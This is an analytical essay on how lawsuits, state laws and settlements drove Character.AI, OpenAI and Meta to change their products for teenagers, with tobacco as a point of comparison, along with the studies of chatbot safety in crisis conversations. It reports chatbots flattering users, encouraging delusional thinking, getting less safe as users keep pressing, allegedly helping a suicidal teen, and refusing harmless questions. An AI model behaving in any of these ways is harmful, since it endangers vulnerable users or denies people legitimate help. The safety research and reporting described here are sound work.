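- The usual tests for a design defect assume that a product has one well-defined function. A grandmother may want photographs of her grandchildren while a business wants customers, so a jury has nothing fixed to measure the platform against.
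- Product liability looks at the product and ignores the maker's intentions, but the families alleged that the companies had deliberately maximised children's use.

She wrote that using product liability here would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole." Her second reason seems the weakest, since a phone also has many uses and is plainly a product. The third is more persuasive, although a company shouldn't escape a claim just because it harmed customers on purpose rather than by accident.

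Negligence covered much of the same conduct, which limited what the families lost. California law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others, and courts make exceptions only for strong policy reasons, which Kuhl did not find. The families alleged that the companies knew of the danger from their own research, which made the harm foreseeable. Kuhl also cited a case in which a scooter rental company owed a duty to a pedestrian who tripped over a scooter a customer had parked badly. A company can be responsible for how it manages its property even when a user's conduct contributes to the injury.

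A month later, Gonzalez Rogers analyzed the product claims in the federal cases feature by feature. The families thus had two ways around Section 230, and neither required a new law.

### The verdicts of March 2026

Juries reached the first two verdicts on consecutive days. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) dates the New Mexico verdict against Meta to 24 March and the Los Angeles verdict against Meta and YouTube to 25 March.

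The Los Angeles jury awarded one young woman $6 million in the first US social media addiction case to reach a jury, according to *Meta Agrees to $17.1 Billion Settlement With State Attorneys General* (2026) by Social Media Victims Law Center, whose founder, Matthew Bergman, helped bring the case. On 9 June, Judge Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta and Google have appealed, and an appeals court could still disagree with Kuhl's treatment of Section 230, on which the verdict depends.

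New Mexico sued as a state, and a jury there found 75,000 violations of a consumer protection law, which brought a penalty of $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August a court there ordered Meta to put another $567 million into a fund for reducing the harm, after finding that the company had substantially contributed to a public nuisance. Meta said it would appeal. In total, the state won 157 times as much as the woman in Los Angeles, but families have filed so many suits that awards like hers could also add up to billions.

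The trials made thousands of internal documents public, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Tobacco plaintiffs did not get comparable access until the 1990s.

### Meta's settlement with the states

The states sued Meta in federal court in 2023. Fortune (2026) explains that they avoided Section 230 by suing over Meta's own design, business practices and statements. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed some of their claims in 2024 but kept many of the deception claims, according to her order on FindLaw.

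California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial on 18 August 2026 in a test case for the other states (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*). Lawyers questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about "Take a Break", a feature that encourages teenagers to close the app. Instagram had introduced it in December 2021, three months after Haugen's documents became public. At one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it, and Meta had not disclosed that figure.

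Meta settled on 26 August, in the second week of a trial that was due to last into October. The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. *Carr Announces Largest Big Tech Settlement in History* (Georgia Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes it as the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from those with the tobacco companies. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. Texas reached a separate agreement, and *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (AEI, 2026) puts the possible total for both at about $18 billion.

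*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. These users get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must silence most notifications at night and during school, hide like counts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a feed that does not use personal data to keep them scrolling. It must also improve its age assurance. An independent auditor will have access to company data and staff and will report to the attorneys general, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Legislators removed a similar audit requirement from SB 243 before it became law.

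Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if competitors such as TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The daily limit would then also fall to one hour. Meta may be willing to pay more in that case because teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram can otherwise just open TikTok. Meta (2026) publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures.

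Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement the same day. The Daily Journal reported that she worried that teenagers would find ways around the controls and that some parents would be unable or unwilling to supervise them. She also questioned whether the extra payments would ever come due, since the other companies were not part of the case. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who did not join the settlement, objected that it omits protections his state had won at trial (Fortune, 2026).

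The settlement pays nothing to injured families, who can continue their own suits. It has also had little time to work. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months from late August 2026 to make the product changes, so they were not yet due in December.

### What the chatbot suits inherited

The Social Media Victims Law Center is the most direct link between the social media and chatbot lawsuits. It sued Meta and Snap in 2022, represented Garcia in 2024, and helped file the seven suits against OpenAI in 2025. Its lawyers already knew how to argue that an app's features caused an injury, and they did so in Garcia's complaint, citing humanlike mannerisms and missing age checks.

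The theory of addictive design also carried over to chatbots. The shared social media complaint compares unpredictable rewards to pulling a lever, and the early version of SB 243 treated rewards in chatbots similarly. The complaint also lists 22 safer designs the companies could have used, including age verification, parental controls and limits on session length. Character.AI and OpenAI later introduced versions of most of these, when the complaint was already available as a guide to what a court or a worried parent might ask for.

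States also took part in both social media and chatbot cases. Kentucky, one of the four states in the Meta trial, had sued Character.AI that January. All eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had joined the Meta settlement seven weeks earlier.

The social media cases explain how quickly the chatbot lawsuits came better than they explain how quickly the companies changed their products. Garcia's lawyers could start with a theory that judges had already accepted in part. But the verdicts of March 2026 can't have caused the product changes, because OpenAI introduced parental controls and Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors several months earlier. The companies may have feared such verdicts, since Kuhl had allowed cases to proceed toward trial, but no public evidence shows how much that fear influenced them.

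Social media companies could also announce features quickly, as "Take a Break" shows. But Meta took much longer to accept a daily limit that a teenager can't lift alone, and did so only during a trial. Character.AI imposed a two-hour limit in 2025 before fully banning open-ended chat for minors, without a court order. This is some evidence that Character.AI moved faster, even accounting for the legal path, but it is only one company and most of its users were adults.

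### Where a chatbot differs from a platform

Section 230 is a smaller obstacle for families suing chatbot companies, because the companies' own systems write the replies. In summarizing the law, Kuhl notes that a provider can be liable for its own speech, within the limits of the First Amendment.

Those limits are a bigger obstacle for the chatbot families than for the social media families. Kuhl compared the platforms' features to the paper of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, and users' posts to the sonnets themselves. The social media families could sue over the features. Missing age checks and a chatbot's memory may count as features too, but the chatbot families object largely to what the chatbot wrote. OpenAI could cite a 1988 case, *McCollum v. CBS*, in which a California court rejected a suit over a suicide that the plaintiff blamed on a song. The court held that the song was not directed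 and intended to cause listeners' imminent suicide. Unlike a song, a chatbot's reply goes to a single person, who may have just described a plan to die, but the families would still struggle to show that anyone intended the result.

Kuhl's reasons for rejecting product liability could also weaken the chatbot families' cases. ChatGPT adapts to each user even more than Instagram does, and people use it for everything from homework to companionship. Her reasoning would apply less well to Character.AI, which has a narrower purpose. Her ruling doesn't bind Judge Schulman in San Francisco, but he may find it persuasive. She dismissed claims for negligent design and negligent failure to warn along with the strict liability claims, because the plaintiffs had based all four on product liability. The Raines' negligence claims could meet the same objection, although a court might let the family rewrite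 them as ordinary negligence.

The chatbot families have better records for proving causation than the social media plaintiffs do. The social media companies compared their accusers to a teenager who attended several high schools and sued them all without saying which one had caused the harm. One of the three plaintiffs in Kuhl's test cases had used four platforms. A chatbot user may also have used several products, as OpenAI says Adam Raine did, but the saved conversations show what the user and the chatbot wrote and when. A jury can read them in order and compare them with what was happening in the user's life, which is much harder to do with thousands of videos in a feed.

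## Whether the product changes reduced harm

Saved conversations can help a jury decide one family's case, and they could also show whether chatbots have become safer for everyone. Only the companies hold them in bulk, so the broadest figures come from OpenAI itself. On 27 October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimates how many users show signs of a crisis and how much better an updated GPT-5 responds to them.

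### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to write detailed guides that define sensitive conversations and acceptable replies. It used the guides to estimate how often such conversations occur in real traffic and how often the model's replies are unacceptable. It also ran the old and new models on deliberately difficult test conversations, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies.

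| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing possible signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| The same share of 800 million people | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Fall in undesired replies in real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
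| Replies that met OpenAI's standard in hard automated tests, before and after | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

The 800 million is the number of weekly users Altman claimed that month, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. ChatGPT had more than a billion by September 2026. If the share showing signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, user growth alone would have raised the number of such users each week from 1.2 million to 1.5 million.

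These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT injured. They include people who were planning suicide before they opened the app, even if the reply persuaded them to call a friend, and they might omit someone the chatbot had talked into a delusion if that person's messages sounded calm. The same person can also be counted in many weeks and in more than one column.

The signs are also hard to detect accurately because they are so rare. Suppose that 700 in a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a system finds all of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. Among those million users, it would flag about 1,000 by mistake, more than the 700 it flagged correctly. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its system to a medical test for a rare disease, and warns that small changes in method can change the estimates a lot.

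The claimed improvements are large, but a 65% fall means little without a starting rate, which OpenAI did not give for real traffic. In the hard tests, which do have a starting rate, the share of replies on suicide and self-harm that failed fell from 23% to 9%. Applying that 9% to the 1.2 million people in the table would be wrong, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

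The clinicians' comparison is the most relevant to the lawsuits because it uses GPT-4o. A 52% fall still leaves almost half of the undesired answers, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. OpenAI defined the standard, ran the tests and had lawsuits to defend, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about the results. But all three methods gave results in the same direction, most likely because the replies did improve.

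### Tests of single replies

The best known outside test came out on the day the Raines sued. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, wrote 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, which clinicians sorted into five levels of risk. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, according to HealthDay (2025), for a total of 9,000 replies. Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbots generally refused to answer the most dangerous questions, such as requests for specific instructions, but were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still lead to harm. ChatGPT directly answered questions in the second-highest risk category 78% of the time, according to 404 Media.

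The study appeared less than three weeks after GPT-5's release, so its results almost certainly describe an earlier version of ChatGPT. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 (which OpenAI has since withdrawn) and GPT-5.2 on the 30 questions. All three answered the very low-risk questions directly every time, while Ash, a mental health chatbot, did so about 5% of the time. A chatbot can score well for caution by refusing to discuss even harmless questions, but that doesn't help a worried parent or a student writing an essay.

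A Stanford-led study, *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (April 2025), used a different standard. The researchers identified what good therapists do, then tested whether models such as GPT-4o did the same. The models expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions and sometimes encouraged delusional thinking, which the researchers thought was probably due to sycophancy. Larger and newer models had the same faults. The study predates GPT-5, and OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It is good evidence about GPT-4o, the model in most of the lawsuits, but weak evidence about its successors.

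Both studies also looked mainly at how a chatbot responds to a given question or situation. OpenAI had admitted that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, and most of the plaintiffs describe months of use.

### Tests of long conversations

Researchers published several longer tests in 2026. *CompanionSafe* (2026) ran ten models through conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. It attempted 1,300 conversations per model at each length. On average, the share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% at one turn to 19.7% at three, 25.1% at five and 28.1% at seven.

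That rise occurs partly because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail. Of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, 16% did so at the first reply, 40% at the second or third, 28% at the fourth or fifth, and 16% at the last two. New failures became less common after the third turn. These results show that a one-message test misses most failures, but they don't show that safeguards weaken as a conversation continues.

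*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) provides better evidence of that. It tracked how the share of safe replies changed with conversation length. Open models gave safe replies 85% to 100% of the time at the first turn, but when the user kept pressing, the share eventually fell as low as 15%. Someone in distress may not push as persistently as a test script does, and these open models were not the ones behind ChatGPT. But the result fits what OpenAI said about its own safety training.

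Knowing the user's age does not seem to stop a chatbot's replies from getting worse during a conversation. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) had one model play a child who asked repeated follow-up questions. Telling the chatbot the child's age improved its replies overall, but they still got worse over the conversation, and the difference in the rate of decline with and without the age was not statistically significant. Age prediction could therefore help a teenager at the start of a conversation without preventing the later decline.

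*SimAI* (2026) offers the most direct comparison with GPT-4o. It simulated 42 vulnerable users, had each one talk at length with three models, and scored the replies for risk and safety. GPT-4o was the riskiest, Claude Opus 4.5 the safest, and Gemini 3 Pro in between. This supports the decision to retire GPT-4o, but it compares three companies' models and can't show how much OpenAI's own models improved. *DelusionEval* tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and still found signs of delusional spirals.

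Long conversations are difficult to score. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) warns that every reply may look harmless while the conversation as a whole shows someone becoming psychotic. But *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that a conversation's average risk per turn correlated strongly (0.87) with the risk score for the whole conversation. That is reassuring for anyone who can only check single replies, although the same automated judge gave both scores and may have missed the same problems in both.

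A company can change some of this behaviour without building a new model. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated patients and found that ChatGPT checked for danger significantly more often when it had special instructions for the role. Once a crisis was clear, the instructions made no significant difference to how often it tried to calm the patient. The first finding is relevant to the Raines' claim that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's instructions, because it suggests that instructions can affect whether a chatbot looks for warning signs.

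### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, promising stronger protections for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom its system judges to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute had already spent weeks testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts. After the launch, it reran the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, more than 4,000 in all. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

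Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that other results got worse. When the institute's clinical reviewers thought a reply should include a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline 33% of the time before the launch and 23% afterwards. Referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

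This is one of the few before-and-after tests by an outside group, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model during the same weeks, and sending a teenager to a parent instead of a hotline is not necessarily worse advice. The institute also has interests on both sides, since it takes some of its funding from companies whose products it tests, and Common Sense Media sponsored the California bill that Newsom vetoed.

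Parental alerts are more sharply disputed. The institute's testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, some for as long as an hour, and no parent got an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) covers one part of the testing, while Fowler counts four alerts across all of it, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

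OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work. *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that alerts can take several hours to start after a parent links an account, so much of the testing may have finished before they were active. The institute answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. The delay may explain many of the failures, but that would not reassure a parent who links an account one evening because their child seems desperate. Fowler says OpenAI disclosed the delay only after the tests.

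The referral failures are harder to dismiss. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports a similar pattern in other research from the same week, in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to direct users to help. The Raines make much the same complaint about OpenAI's monitoring.

### How many teenagers the safeguards reach

On the day the institute published its results, OpenAI released its own figures on teenagers in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. Teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). In nearly half of the chats where a break reminder appeared, the teenager paused or left within five minutes.

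The average is a poor guide to the teenagers most at risk, who are probably among the heaviest users. Two percent of every 10 million teenagers on ChatGPT would be 200,000. The reminder figure has no comparison group, and some of those teenagers would have stopped within five minutes anyway. To measure the reminder's effect, OpenAI could show it to a random half of eligible users and compare how many in each group stop.

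None of these figures gives the share of teenagers whose parents have linked an account, and that share limits how much parental controls can do. If one family in ten links its accounts, even perfect alerts would miss the other nine. Few teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break", which suggests that uptake of parental controls could also be low.

OpenAI's figures also leave out teenagers it mistakes for adults. Over a week, the institute's testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts mentioning puberty, locker combinations and homework. ChatGPT never moved the testers to the teenage version, even after they wrote that they were 13 and it acknowledged their age in a reply. The system classifies accounts rather than prompts, so this doesn't amount to 1,000 separate failures. It also relies partly on an account's age and usage patterns, which are hard to judge in a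 new account. But the test shows that a user can tell ChatGPT they are a child and remain in the adult version for days.

A proper error rate would include both the share of minors the system treats as adults and the share of adults it treats as minors. As with Character.AI's age checks, complaints mostly reveal mistakes about adults, who can verify their age with a selfie, The Decoder reports. Estimating the share of minors treated as adults would require a sample of users whose real ages are known.

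Stricter rules could also push teenagers towards apps with weaker ones. A company's figures improve when its most troubled users leave, even if those users are no safer. Where they go matters, because some chatbots check for danger less often than others. In the tests on simulated patients, a Character.AI persona did so less often than the specially instructed versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. A single company's data can't reveal this shift, but repeated surveys of teenagers could. The institute's 2026 survey found that 67% of those aged 9 to 17 had used an AI chatbot and that 40% mentioned ChatGPT. Asking the same questions every year, including which companion apps they use, would show whether bans such as Character.AI's reduce the use of companion chatbots or just move it to other apps.

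### Two deaths after the safeguards

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2025. He had used ChatGPT since early 2023, at first mostly for silly stories and jokes. On Valentine's Day 2024 he told it that he loved it, to see what it would say, and it replied, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, when he was using GPT-4o, the reply was "I love you too," according to 404 Media's *Tell Everyone*.

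His mother, Stephanie Gray, has sued OpenAI and Altman. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges*, she alleges that ChatGPT had information about his mental health struggles and still presented death as peaceful and nothing to fear. OpenAI called his death "very tragic" and said it was reviewing the claims. According to the complaint, police found him three days after his last long exchange, which ended in late October. Since he died in November, the exchange must have ended on 29 October or later, at least two days after OpenAI announced its improvements.

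By then, OpenAI had said it was switching sensitive conversations to safer models. The records of Gordon's chats should show which model wrote the replies. If it was GPT-4o, the system either missed the danger or did not switch models when it should have. If it was a newer model, the improved training failed. These failures would need different remedies, so the answer matters beyond his mother's claim.

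Mathias Habib died in April 2026, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, introduced parental controls and begun to use age prediction. His father alleges that after the boy mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and brought up dark existential ideas unprompted. In late March, Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts. On 22 April he allegedly said that he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and Focal News reports that, according to the suit, ChatGPT complied.

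His lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause, according to Tech Justice Law. If that is true, OpenAI could not use its main argument against the Raines, that Adam was at risk long before he used ChatGPT. But families do not always know what a teenager is going through, and OpenAI has not yet tested these claims in court. The philosophical conversations may also have been harder to recognise as dangerous than an explicit mention of suicide, though this does not apply to the alleged request in April.

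If the allegations are accurate, each case shows that a serious failure could still happen after OpenAI had announced its safeguards. But two cases cannot show whether such failures had become rarer, just as two deaths among people wearing seat belts cannot show whether a seat belt law saves lives.

### What would show a fall in harm

To calculate a rate, researchers need to know how many people were exposed and how many would have died anyway. Roughly 9 in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 90,000 of a billion ChatGPT users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. If a new safeguard prevented 900 of those deaths, the total would fall by 1%, a drop that ordinary year-to-year variation could easily hide.

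The number of lawsuits does not reveal much about whether the changes reduced harm either. The coordinated cases against OpenAI multiplied during 2026, but families often sue long after a death, and publicity and experienced lawyers encourage more of them to come forward. The number could keep rising for years after the product became safer.

Medical case reports have a similar problem. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* cites evidence that an unusually high share of people in reported cases of "AI psychosis" were having their first psychotic episode. This could mean that chatbots endanger people with no previous illness. It could also mean that doctors are more likely to ask about chatbots, or publish a case, when a patient has no psychiatric history.

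The most practical measure would be the rate of dangerous replies in real conversations. Independent researchers could take a random sample of conversations every few months, apply the same definition each time, and report both how many users were in crisis and how often the chatbot gave them a dangerous reply. OpenAI has the data for this, but it warned in October 2025 that changes in its methods might make later figures impossible to compare. California's annual reports will not provide this rate because they leave out the chatbots' failures.

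Even that would measure only the chatbot's replies. To measure injuries more directly, coroners and emergency departments could routinely ask about chatbot use, as doctors ask about alcohol, and researchers could follow consenting users over time. Non-fatal self-harm is much more common than suicide, so a study could detect a change in it with far fewer people.

Gradual launches could also help show whether protections work. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens to accounts in stages, so some teenagers had the new protections before others. If the order was close to random, comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the protections from everything else that changed that summer. OpenAI would only have to record who received the protections first and let outside researchers see the results. It would not have to withhold them from anyone for longer than it already did.

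## The timings compared and why they differ

No one has yet shown that chatbots are harming fewer people, so the last of the seven dates is still blank for Character.AI and OpenAI. Most of the earlier dates are certain enough to compare with those for tobacco and social media.

In the table, every interval except the first starts with a lawsuit: Ira Lowe's against R.J. Reynolds (10 March 1954), Tammy Rodriguez's against Meta and Snap (January 2022), Megan Garcia's against Character.AI (22 October 2024) or the Raines' against OpenAI (26 August 2025). "Open" means the event had not happened by 5 December 2026.

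| Interval | Tobacco | Social media | Character.AI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to suit | At least 15 years, from a 1939 report on lung cancer | 4 to 5 years, from a 2017 study | 8 months | 4½ months |
| Suit to first product change | Unclear, since filters spread during the 1950s | Below zero, since "Take a Break" came a month before the suit | 1 day | 34 days |
| Suit to major restriction | At least 15 years, to the ban on broadcast advertising | 4 years 7 months, to Meta's settlement | 13 months, to the ban on minors' open-ended chat | Open after 15 months |
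| Suit to law | 11 years 10 months, to warning labels | No clear date, since courts blocked two California laws | 12½ months in New York, 14 in California | 2 months in New York, 4 in California |
| Suit to compensation | About 42 years to Grady Carter's verdict, 44 years 8 months to the general settlement | 4 years 2 months, to a verdict now under appeal | 14½ months, to the settlement | Open after 15 months |
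| Suit to measured fall in harm | About 10 years, to a lasting fall in cigarette consumption | Open after almost 5 years | Open after 25 months | Open after 15 months |

Setzer died on 28 February 2024. His mother sued 237 days later. Character.AI closed open-ended chat to minors 399 days after the lawsuit and 636 days, or about 21 months, after his death. The Raines sued 137 days after their son died, and OpenAI launched parental controls 34 days after the lawsuit and 171 days after his death.

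Some cells depend on judgement. In a complaint, Kentucky's Attorney General argues that Character.AI's restriction was "not a complete ban" because minors could still use a feature called Stories, which allegedly produced explicit and romantic scenarios. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens 357 days after the Raines sued, but teenagers can still hold open-ended conversations on it, so that cell stays open. The short intervals between the Raines' suit and the two state laws are also misleading, because when the Raines sued, New York had already enacted its law and California's bill was seven months old.

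The last row changes the comparison with tobacco. American cigarette consumption began its lasting decline about ten years after Lowe sued and more than thirty years before the general settlement. With chatbots, the laws and the first settlement came before any measured fall in harm. Character.AI settled in a thirty-seventh of the time the tobacco companies took, but the time until harm falls matters most. About two years have passed since the first chatbot-harm lawsuit, and nobody knows when that fall will come.

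Cigarette consumption and undesired chatbot replies are both only stand-ins for harm. Researchers have measured how many deaths smoking causes, but nobody has established how many injuries follow from a given number of bad replies. The 65% fall in undesired replies about suicide that OpenAI reported 62 days after the Raines sued is therefore weaker evidence of reduced harm than a fall in smoking would be. OpenAI also produced the figure itself.

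### Other starting points

Counting from a lawsuit flatters whichever company a family sues late. The next table measures the same two responses from other events.

| Starting event | To Character.AI's ban | To ChatGPT's parental controls |
|---|---|---|
| Product launch, in late 2022 for both | About 36 months | 34 months |
| First press report of a chatbot-linked death, in March 2023 | 32 months | 30 months |
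| Death behind the first suit against the company | 21 months | 5½ months |
| First suit against the company | 13 months | 1 month |

OpenAI responded almost twelve times as fast as Character.AI after the lawsuits, but the two companies took about the same time measured from launch, and OpenAI's response was much weaker. Character.AI's ban came two years after the first known death, Juliana Peralta's, and four years after Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company. Harrison Dupré dates the founding to November 2021.

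The advantage over tobacco also shrinks but doesn't disappear. California's law took effect 14 months after Garcia sued, while cigarette warning labels took effect 142 months after Lowe sued, a ratio of ten to one. If we count instead from when the danger reached a wide public, in March 2023 for companion chatbots and December 1952 for cigarettes, the intervals are 33 months and 157 months, a ratio of less than five to one.

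### Exposure before correction

Calendar time also leaves out how many people used the product during the wait for a response. A rough measure of exposure is the user-year, one person using a product for one year.

ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 and had about 700 million weekly users when the Raines sued, 33 months later. If its use had grown in a straight line, it would have averaged 350 million users over 2.75 years, or about 960 million user-years. Growth was probably faster towards the end, which would make the true total lower. If 50 million Americans smoked throughout the years after Lowe's suit, roughly the number implied by the 1965 adult smoking rate of 41.9%, they would have accumulated 590 million smoker-years in the almost twelve years before warning labels appeared, and 2.2 billion before the general settlement. ChatGPT may therefore have accumulated more user-years before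 the Raines sued than American smokers accumulated smoker-years between Lowe's suit and warning labels.

Even OpenAI's fastest response covers a lot of people. Thirty-four days at 700 million users comes to 65 million user-years.

Counting every user exaggerates the danger, because a year of asking ChatGPT for recipes is not as dangerous as a year of smoking. A more relevant group is the 0.15% of weekly users who, by OpenAI's estimate, show signs of suicidal planning. At 700 million users, that is about a million people a week, or 5 million user-weeks over the 34 days. Most of them were presumably adults, so parental controls could not have helped them, and some may have benefited from having ChatGPT to talk to.

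Character.AI's numbers are much smaller. According to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, it had roughly 20 million monthly users at the time of the ban, about 10% of them under 18. Two million minors would account for 2.2 million user-years over the 13 months after Garcia sued, or 3.5 million over the 21 months after Setzer's death. The chief executive said the share of minors had been falling, so the company may have exposed more of them earlier.

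Compared with tobacco, chatbots look worse when measured by people's exposure before correction than by the time correction takes. A product that reaches hundreds of millions of people in three years must be corrected much faster than a slower-growing one to keep exposure at the same level.

### Why the chatbot companies moved faster

Any explanation has to fit social media as well as tobacco, because Instagram shares many of the features that might account for the chatbot companies' speed.

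Companies can change software faster than physical products, but they don't always choose to. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update from every user in about a day, while a cigarette company that changes its product has to retool factories and wait for shops to sell the old packs. Meta can change Instagram as easily as OpenAI can change ChatGPT, yet it took more than four and a half years to accept a daily limit that teenagers can't lift.

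Software changes are also easy to reverse. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a week of removing it. Character.AI's ban now depends partly on Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which won the auction for the app, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18 and has promised to maintain the company's safety standards, but the announcement doesn't mention the ban. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

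Saved conversations gave the families evidence that smokers never had. Rose Cipollone's lawyers had to reconstruct forty years of her habits, whereas the Raines found months of messages on their son's phone. The logs help explain why a family could sue so soon and why reporters took the story seriously. But having logs doesn't always lead to a quick lawsuit. Juliana Peralta's conversations also survived, yet her parents sued 22 months after she died. In Belgium, Pierre's widow had his logs, but there were no reports of a suit.

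Setzer died right after exchanging messages with a chatbot, so his mother had an obvious reason to suspect it. A smoker may develop cancer decades after the first cigarette, which explains why the first tobacco suit came so late. That delay explains much less of the 44 years after the suit, because Lowe already had lung cancer when he sued.

The victims' age seems to have affected whom the companies protected more than how soon they acted. Setzer, Peralta and Raine were all under 18, and the quickest or strictest changes were for minors. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 99 days after the seven suits of November 2025, six of which concerned adults. Meetali Jain, whose Tech Justice Law represents several families, complained that Character.AI's ban on teens left the features that foster dependence in place for adults (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid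 mounting lawsuits*). Most of the social media plaintiffs were also children, but their cases moved slowly.

Prepared lawyers made a larger difference to the lawsuits. Garcia contacted Jain in May 2024, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026), and filed a detailed complaint five months later. The same two legal groups sued for the Texas families 48 days after that, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. After Judge Conway let most of Garcia's case proceed, the law professor Eric Goldman predicted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that more plaintiffs' lawyers would bring such cases.

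The tobacco litigation fits this explanation well. For forty years most of the smokers' lawyers worked alone. Sixty well-funded firms joined forces in March 1994, Mississippi sued two months later, and the general settlement came 4 years 8 months after the firms combined. Meta settled with the states 4 years 7 months after Rodriguez sued. These are only two cases, and leaks of the tobacco companies' internal documents at around the time the firms combined also helped. But much of the gap between tobacco and social media may be the time lawyers and states took to organise.

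Character.AI changed its app one day after the first suit, long before any judge had ruled, probably because the changes cost little. Good lawyers can't explain that speed. A pop-up with a hotline number costs almost nothing, and optional parental controls aren't much more expensive. OpenAI risked losing paying subscribers when it removed GPT-4o, and it reversed that decision when they protested. A daily limit reduces the time Instagram can show advertisements, and Meta accepted one only during a trial. The tobacco companies could not have corrected most of the harm without selling far fewer cigarettes.

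Character.AI's ban looks like an exception, because it removed a large part of what the app offered to two million people. But it may have cost the company little money. Bot Mutiny, relaying 404 Media's account of the bankruptcy filings, reports that computing cost $10 million a month in 2025 and that total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. If minors accounted for a tenth of both, they brought in at most $530,000 a month and cost $1 million, so losing them could have saved the company money. This estimate assumes that teenagers paid and chatted as much as adults did, and ignores the computing that their replacement features needed.

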